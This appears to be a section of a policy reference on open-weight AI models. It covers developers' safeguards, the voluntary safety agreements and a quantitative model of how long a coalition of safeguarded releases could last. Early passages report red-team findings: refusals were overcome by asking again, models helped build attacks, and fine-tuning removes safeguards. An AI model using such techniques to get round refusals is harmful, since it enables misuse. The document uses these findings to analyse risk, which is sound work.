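| DeepSeek | China | V4-Pro, April 2026 | Occasional refusals, which repeated requests overcame | China |
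| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, April 2026 | Unknown | China |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| MiniMax | China | M2.7, March 2026 | Unknown | Seoul |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | Unknown | Seoul, EU code |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo, December 2026 | Unknown | Seoul, EU code |
| Meta | United States | Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Unknown | Seoul, White House |
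| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Less biology data in training; refusals, which fine-tuning removes | Seoul, EU code, White House |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron 3, from December 2025 | Unknown | Seoul, White House |
| Google | United States | Gemma 4, April 2026 | Unknown | Seoul, EU code, White House |

The little evidence available on safeguards is discouraging. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro sometimes refused, mainly when asked to reverse-engineer programs, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 helped to develop attacks without refusing. None of these results required fine-tuning the models.

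OpenAI went furthest of the developers in the table whose safeguards are known, but reducing the biology data for gpt-oss had little visible effect. The evidence includes no case of a leading developer's open models passing an independent test of resistance to fine-tuning.

Cost may make this worse. In AISI's tests, a full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far, but about 70 attempts with it cost the same as one with a closed model. A slightly weaker open model might therefore be comparable for an attacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed.

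### What the developers have promised

Most of these companies have signed at least one safety agreement. Joining any of the four main agreements is voluntary. The signatures in the table come mostly from the lists published when each agreement began, so some may be out of date.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), and a few others, such as MiniMax and Nvidia, joined later. They promised to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable, to explain how they would keep their models within those limits, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't do so. A company that took this seriously might conclude that it should not publish a dangerous model's weights. But each company chooses its own limits and safeguards.

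In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, signed commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about how they manage risks. The commitments resemble the Seoul commitments but put less emphasis on stopping when a risk is too high.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to what a coalition would need. Its safety chapter calls for developers to use safeguards robust enough to withstand deliberate attacks, such as fine-tuning, and to take account of how they release the model. For an open-weight model, a safeguard that a user could remove in an afternoon would presumably be inadequate. Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, saying the code created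 legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

However, the safety chapter applies only to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can also classify smaller models as posing it. Epoch AI has compute estimates for four of the five models with which Chinese developers first passed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's level. All four are below the threshold, at 4.0 to 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.3 × 10^25. Even DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 9.7 × 10^24, falls just short of the threshold.

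The fourth agreement is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. According to NDTV Profit's report on the signing, the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might question an open release, but the reported terms contain nothing specific about weights.

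No agreement clearly requires every open-weight model above some capability level to have safeguards that survive modification. The European code requires something similar of the few signatories and models it covers, but leaves room for argument about how robust the safeguards must be. A coalition would need a more precise requirement, for instance that an outside team must fail to recover a hazardous capability after fine-tuning the model with a stated amount of compute. Without such a test, a member could honestly claim to have kept the agreement even if its safeguard lasted several minutes.

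The existing agreements would still be useful to a coalition because they show that rival companies will sometimes accept common rules, and that some Chinese and American developers have signed the same document. But no single agreement includes all the developers in the table. Moonshot and Xiaomi, which have published some of the strongest open models of 2026, are not known to have signed any of the four. A coalition limited to known signatories would not have included the developer of the world's best open model in December.

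### Governments and the decision to publish

Governments could also reduce the number of open releases. In the summer of 2026, officials in Washington argued about whether to restrict Chinese open models. Hindustan Times reported in July that some members of the Trump administration wanted to put the developers on trade blacklists or warn American companies not to use their models. These officials worried about losing the American lead in AI, about new opportunities for hacking, and about Chinese developers using distillation to copy American models.

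According to Mozilla, the US government had debated a ban by September and declined to impose one. It continued to apply pressure, and on 8 September the agencies published their advisory accusing Moonshot of distillation. But that accusation concerned copying, and a developer could stop copying without adding any safeguards.

A ban on Chinese models would have done little for a coalition. It might have stopped American companies from using the models, but criminals would have kept their copies and other countries could have continued to host the weights. It would also have weakened any American influence over the developers. Allowing Chinese models into the American market only with tested safeguards would give companies such as Moonshot a reason to join a coalition, and a ban would remove that reason.

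Restrictions on closed models can also backfire by increasing demand for open ones, which gives new developers more reason to make them. Earlier in 2026, the American government tried to limit Claude Fable 5 to American citizens, and the model became unavailable worldwide for three weeks. Hindustan Times reports that this prompted many companies to try open-weight alternatives, which nobody could take away from them.

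The Chinese government may have more influence over the number of releases than the US government. In July, it was reportedly considering limits on foreigners' access to Chinese AI, possibly including downloads of open weights. All five known open-weight developers at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's level were Chinese companies, so an effective limit could greatly reduce the number of new releases. The limit would have to be strict, because one person with a copy of the weights could post them abroad. The government had not stopped such releases by November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

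## How long a coalition could cover every comparable release

The simple model below, developed for this reference, combines falling training costs with developers' release habits to give a rough estimate of how long a coalition could cover every comparable release. Its inputs are round, illustrative numbers, so the results are more useful for comparing situations than for predicting dates.

### The model

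Suppose that a coalition member has just made the first open release at some capability level, with safeguards that work. N0 developers, including that member, can already train a comparable model. As the cost falls by a factor of r each year, more developers become able to, and after t years their number is

N(t) = N0 e^(gt), where g = α ln r

Here α describes how steeply the number of developers able to release a comparable model rises as the required budget falls. If α is 0.5, the number doubles when the budget falls to a quarter of its previous level.

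Each able developer outside the coalition releases an unprotected comparable model at a yearly rate λ. If λ is 0.2, an outsider has an 18% chance of doing so within a year. What matters is how many developer-years the outsiders have accumulated. For example, three outsiders accumulate six developer-years in two years. If this total is E(T) after T years, the probability that coverage has lasted that long is

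exp(−λ E(T))

The probability that coverage still holds falls to one half when λE(T) reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. If λ is 0.2, that happens once outsiders have accumulated about 3.5 developer-years.

E(T) depends on who joins. If a constant share m of able developers always belongs to the coalition, then

E(T) = (1 − m) N0 (e^(gT) − 1)/g

and the median coverage period is

T = (1/g) ln[1 + g ln 2 / (λ(1 − m)N0)]

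A coalition might instead recruit nine of ten developers at the start and no newcomers. In that case

E(T) = 10(e^(gT) − 1)/g − 9T

and the median has to be found numerically. The table gives median coverage periods in years, with N0 at 10, α at 0.5 and λ at 0.2. The four values of r combine growth in hardware price-performance of 1.3 a year with catch-up progress of about 1.7, 3, 10 and 60, which covers most of the published estimates.

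| Who belongs | r = 2.23 | r = 3.9 | r = 13 | r = 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of able developers at all times | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 90% at all times | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 99% at all times | 6.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Nine of the first ten, and no newcomers | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Take r = 13 and 90% membership. The coalition starts with one outsider and has 3.6 after a year, and together they accumulate 3.5 developer-years in about 1.3 years. (A membership of 99% can't literally hold among ten developers, so it is best read as an average.)

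The duration of coverage varies widely around these medians. In the same example, coverage has a 10% chance of ending within five months and a 10% chance of lasting more than 2.1 years. A government that wanted 90% confidence could count on only about five months, and the same would be true at r = 3.9.

### Why membership can matter more than the speed of progress

The coalition's membership determines how many outsiders there are on the first day, and falling costs add more only gradually. If half of the able developers stay out, the five initial outsiders accumulate 3.5 developer-years in about eight months even if costs never fall. Faster progress can't shorten that period by much, since raising r from 2.23 to 78 reduces the median only from 0.6 years to 0.4.

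If 99% of developers belong to the coalition, coverage lasts long enough for growth in their number to matter, and the same change in r reduces the median duration from 6.7 years to 2.0. Slower progress therefore helps a coalition most when it has already recruited nearly every developer. Export controls or secrecy about training methods would do little for a coalition that half the developers have not joined.

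Recruiting newcomers would extend a coalition's coverage more than recruiting the last founder. At r = 13, a coalition of nine founders and no newcomers would cover every comparable release for a median of about seven months. Adding the tenth founder would extend that by less than three weeks. Adding half of the newcomers would extend it by more than two months, and adding nine in ten of them would more than double it. A coalition that stopped recruiting after a successful launch would lose most of the benefit.

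Full coverage also depends on members keeping their promises. If each member had a 2% chance per year of publishing an unprotected model, the median duration of full coverage with 90% membership at r = 13 would fall from 1.3 years to 0.9. Even this small risk matters because there are nine members for every outsider.

### How much the inputs matter

The next table changes one input at a time, with r at 13. The figures are again medians in years.

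| Change | 90% belong at all times | Nine founders, no newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0.5, λ = 0.2) | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| α = 0.25 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| α = 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| λ = 0.05 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| λ = 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| λ = 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Counts of models provide some evidence for an α of about 0.5. In the data that Kumar and Manning used, developers had released 4 models above 10^25 FLOP by 2023, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. Lowering the requirement from 10^25 to 10^24 therefore multiplied the count by 4.8, which implies an α of 0.68, and lowering it to 10^23 multiplied the count by another 2.8, which implies 0.45. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP and 33 above 10^25, which implies 0.50. The number of developers could rise more or less steeply than the number of models, because some developers release many models and others only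 one.

The curve also seems to flatten with distance from the frontier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 3 models above 10^28 FLOP, 27 above 10^27, 81 above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25. Successive tenfold reductions in the compute threshold therefore multiply the count by 9, 3 and about 2. Part of this flattening is probably an artefact, since their data miss many weaker models. If the flattening is real, the number of outsiders would grow quickly at first for a coalition at the frontier, then more slowly.

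In both forecasts, the number of models above a fixed amount of compute also grows more slowly than exponentially. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP nearly doubles in 2025 but grows by only 41% in 2028. If the number of able developers in the model grew linearly from the same initial rate, the median for 90% membership at r = 13 would be 1.7 years instead of 1.3.

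### What past releases suggest

The dated count of open-weight developers provides a rough check. If the first few developers to publish at a given level had formed a coalition with excellent safeguards, it would have covered every comparable release until the next developer published.

| Coalition | Coverage at GPT-4's level | Coverage at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's level |
|---|---|---|
| The first developer alone | 1 day | 58 days |
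| The first two | 2 months | Over 5 months |
| The first four | 5 months | Over 8 months |
| The first nine | 14 to 19 months | Unknown |

The range in the last row depends on whether xAI's Grok 2 counts. Either figure is about twice the seven to ten months that the model gives for nine founders without newcomers at r = 13 or 3.9. However, this hypothetical coalition was chosen with hindsight. In July 2024 its organisers would have had to recruit Moonshot and OpenAI, which released open models at this level only about a year later, and to know that these two mattered more than dozens of other companies.

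The number of open-weight developers at GPT-4's level doubled from five to ten in 9 to 14 months, which is an annual growth rate (g) of 0.6 to 0.9. The model predicts 0.68 if costs fall 3.9-fold a year (r = 3.9) and 1.28 if they fall thirteenfold (r = 13). If costs really fell thirteenfold a year, α was probably closer to 0.3 than to 0.5, or many developers that could have published chose not to.

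Epoch AI's count of developers with a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP grew faster, from one in March 2023 to twelve by mid-2025, roughly tripling each year. Starting from a single developer exaggerates the rate, but the count leaves out developers that reached the same capability with less compute. The list includes a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, which few people organising a coalition in 2023 would have thought to invite.

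### Why a constant release rate is unrealistic

The weakest assumption is probably that all outsiders are equally likely to publish each year. Of the ten developers known to have reached Claude 3.7 Sonnet's level, only five had published a model that good, and an average λ describes neither group well.

Developers that intend to publish also tend to do it quickly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares five releases. The weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day their developers announced them, those of Kimi K3 eleven days later, and those of GPT-2's largest version 264 days later. Commey chose the five to illustrate different kinds of release, so they don't show how common each kind is. But a developer that has kept a model closed for a year is probably less likely to publish it in the next month than one that has just finished training.

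A different version of the model captures this. Suppose that all ten founders belong, and that a share s of newcomers both stay out and publish as soon as they can. The median coverage period is then

T = (1/g) ln[1 + ln 2/(sN0)]

If half of the newcomers publish at once and none of them join, coverage lasts a median of five weeks at r = 13 and ten weeks at r = 3.9. If the coalition recruits nine in ten of these would-be publishers before they release anything, the medians rise to eight months and fifteen months. These periods are much shorter than those in the first table, and they depend almost entirely on finding the would-be publishers early. Recruiting the other newcomers doesn't extend coverage, because they would have kept their models closed anyway.

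### The unilateralist's curse

The model also assumes that outsiders decide independently. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why independent decisions are dangerous even when everyone means well. Suppose that N people can each take an action that would in fact be harmful, and that each has a probability p of mistakenly judging it beneficial. The probability that at least one of them acts is

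1 − (1 − p)^N

In their example, the true value of the action is −1, and each person's estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each person therefore has a 16% chance of thinking the action is worthwhile. The chance that someone acts is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. This happens even if nobody is selfish or biased towards acting, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and a larger group is more likely to contain someone who is far too optimistic.

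Developers deciding whether to publish an unprotected model are in a similar position. A λ of 0.2 gives each outsider an 18% chance of publishing within a year, which is roughly the rate to expect from well-meaning developers who disagree this much about the danger. Commercial motives could raise the rate further.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence or accept a group decision, such as a majority vote, even if they still disagree with it. Someone who can't communicate with the others can still reason that their own decision matters only if everyone else has held back, which is a sign that their own estimate is too high. In the paper's example, one of two people able to act should do so only if they estimate the value of acting at above 0.54, and one of four only if they estimate it at above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly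 argues that the curse does not apply to agents as such.

If outsiders reasoned this way, a large coalition would lower λ as well as the number of outsiders, because every member's restraint would be evidence that publishing is a bad idea. But outsiders might also reason that someone else will soon publish anyway, so their own release can do little harm. OpenAI used a version of this argument for gpt-oss. That argument becomes more tempting as the number of able developers grows, so λ could rise when costs are falling fastest.

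Developers may also make the same mistakes, because they read the same research and run similar tests. The coalition would then face fewer separate chances of failure. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.36 for all outsiders. The average is still 0.2, but the median time for 90% membership at r = 13 rises from 1.3 years to 1.5.

Some past agreements to hold back have lasted, and others have not. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues report that this voluntary moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975. But it had to last only months, and the participants worked in one profession in one country.

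The hydrogen bomb is a less encouraging case. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept the secret. Then staff at a magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy prevented proper public scrutiny. A coalition of developers would most likely fail in the same way, when a newcomer matches its members' capabilities but makes a different decision, even if the members still agree with one another.

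Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. The point is a fair objection to a general rule of conformity, and many advocates of open models see themselves as dissenters like Ellsberg. It is less persuasive against a narrow rule about models that could help someone start a pandemic, because one bad release could outweigh many good ones and nobody could reverse it.

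### Pressure, theft and unclear thresholds

Outsiders in the model ignore the coalition, but members could try to influence them. For example, members could share safety methods that are expensive to develop, and member cloud companies could refuse to host unprotected models. If these measures halved λ, the median for 90% membership at r = 13 would rise from 1.3 years to 1.8. But a successful coalition could also raise λ, since the only company to offer an unrestricted model would have that market to itself.

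The model counts only deliberate releases, but someone could also steal or leak a closed model's weights. Thefts and leaks at a rate of 0.1 a year would reduce the 1.3 years to 1.2. The effect is small because the outsiders' combined release rate starts at 0.2 a year and soon rises well above that.

Whether a release ends coverage is also a matter of degree. If a misuser would accept a model that costs half as much to train as the original, then with α at 0.5, about 14 developers rather than 10 could train one at the start, and coverage would last 1.1 years rather than 1.3. Coverage could also end much earlier for phishing than for laboratory work.

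### Published estimates

Few people have estimated how long a coalition could cover every comparable release. Scher and colleagues guessed that if only the United States and China paused, someone else would catch up in a couple of years. Commey's paper has the closest published model, but it describes a single company withholding an AI model rather than a group publishing with safeguards.

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries obtain an adequate substitute at a constant rate of 0.95 per year, and the many people defending against them at 0.70 per year. The average waits are then about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Each rate is the sum of the rates for every route to a substitute, including theft, distillation and other developers' releases, just as outsiders' rates are added here. The waits are similar to those in the middle of the first table, but Commey chose the rates for illustration,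 so the similarity doesn't confirm the table's figures. He lists the time sophisticated actors need to obtain a substitute as one of six quantities that remain unmeasured.

His paper also has a formula for whether defenders will finish in time. If defenders complete their work at a rate μ and adversaries obtain a substitute at a rate h, the chance that defenders finish first, within a period of τ years, is

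μ/(μ + h) × [1 − e^(−(μ + h)τ)]

If defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, the chance is only 11% for a one-year period, and a longer period hardly improves it. With Commey's baseline rates, under which selected defenders need about five months on average, the chance is 70%. To know whether its coverage period was long enough, a coalition would need a similar estimate of how fast defenders work.

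### Weights that are already public

Published weights remain accessible permanently (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025), so a coalition can't cover a capability that someone has already released without protection. If comparable unprotected weights are already public when the first member releases its model, the coverage period is zero, however many developers join later.

This was arguably true for some biology tasks when OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, since the weights of DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 were already public. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on tests of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A coalition founded that month could have protected the public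 only from capabilities that R1 and K2 lacked.

The range of capability left for a coalition to cover was fairly narrow at the end of 2026. On the index that Raschka uses, the best closed model scored 368 on 3 December and the best open one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. If K3.1 Pro has no lasting safeguards, a new coalition could cover only models that score above 337. Closed models had passed that score just three months earlier. The range could be wider for a particular danger, such as help with pathogens, if K3.1 Pro is weaker there than its overall score suggests.

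Developers can also improve a model after its weights are published. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that people may find ways to make a model considerably more capable than pre-release tests suggested. An unprotected model just below the coalition's level might therefore cross it after some further training, which costs far less than training from scratch. Many more than ten developers could afford this, so the coalition would do well to set its level some way above the best unprotected model.

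### One leading developer outside the coalition

The model treats all outsiders alike, but a coalition that lacks one of the leading open-weight developers is likely to miss a comparable release sooner. Moonshot, which is not known to have signed any of the main safety agreements, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, the weights of Kimi K3 98 days later, on 27 July, and those of Kimi K3.1 Pro 100 days after that, on 4 November.

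Suppose every developer except Moonshot joins the coalition, and a member is the first to publish a model at a new level. If this happens at a random point in Moonshot's schedule, the average wait for Moonshot's next model is about 50 days. If that model reaches the new level and lacks built-in safeguards, coverage ends when it is released. If Moonshot needs one more generation to reach that level, coverage lasts about 150 days. In the first 50 days, the number of developers able to release a comparable model would grow only from 10 to about 12, even at r = 13, so falling costs would have had almost no effect.

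An ordinary outsider in the model publishes once every five years on average. A developer that publishes every 100 days releases as often as about 18 ordinary outsiders combined, so recruiting it would help a new coalition more than recruiting a dozen companies that might one day train a comparable model.

If the leading outsider publishes first, coverage never begins. Amazon's Ergo, for example, came out 27 days after K3.1 Pro and scored lower, at 323 on Raschka's index. Even perfect safeguards in Ergo would have made little difference to someone who could misuse K3.1 Pro instead, unless Ergo was better at the task.
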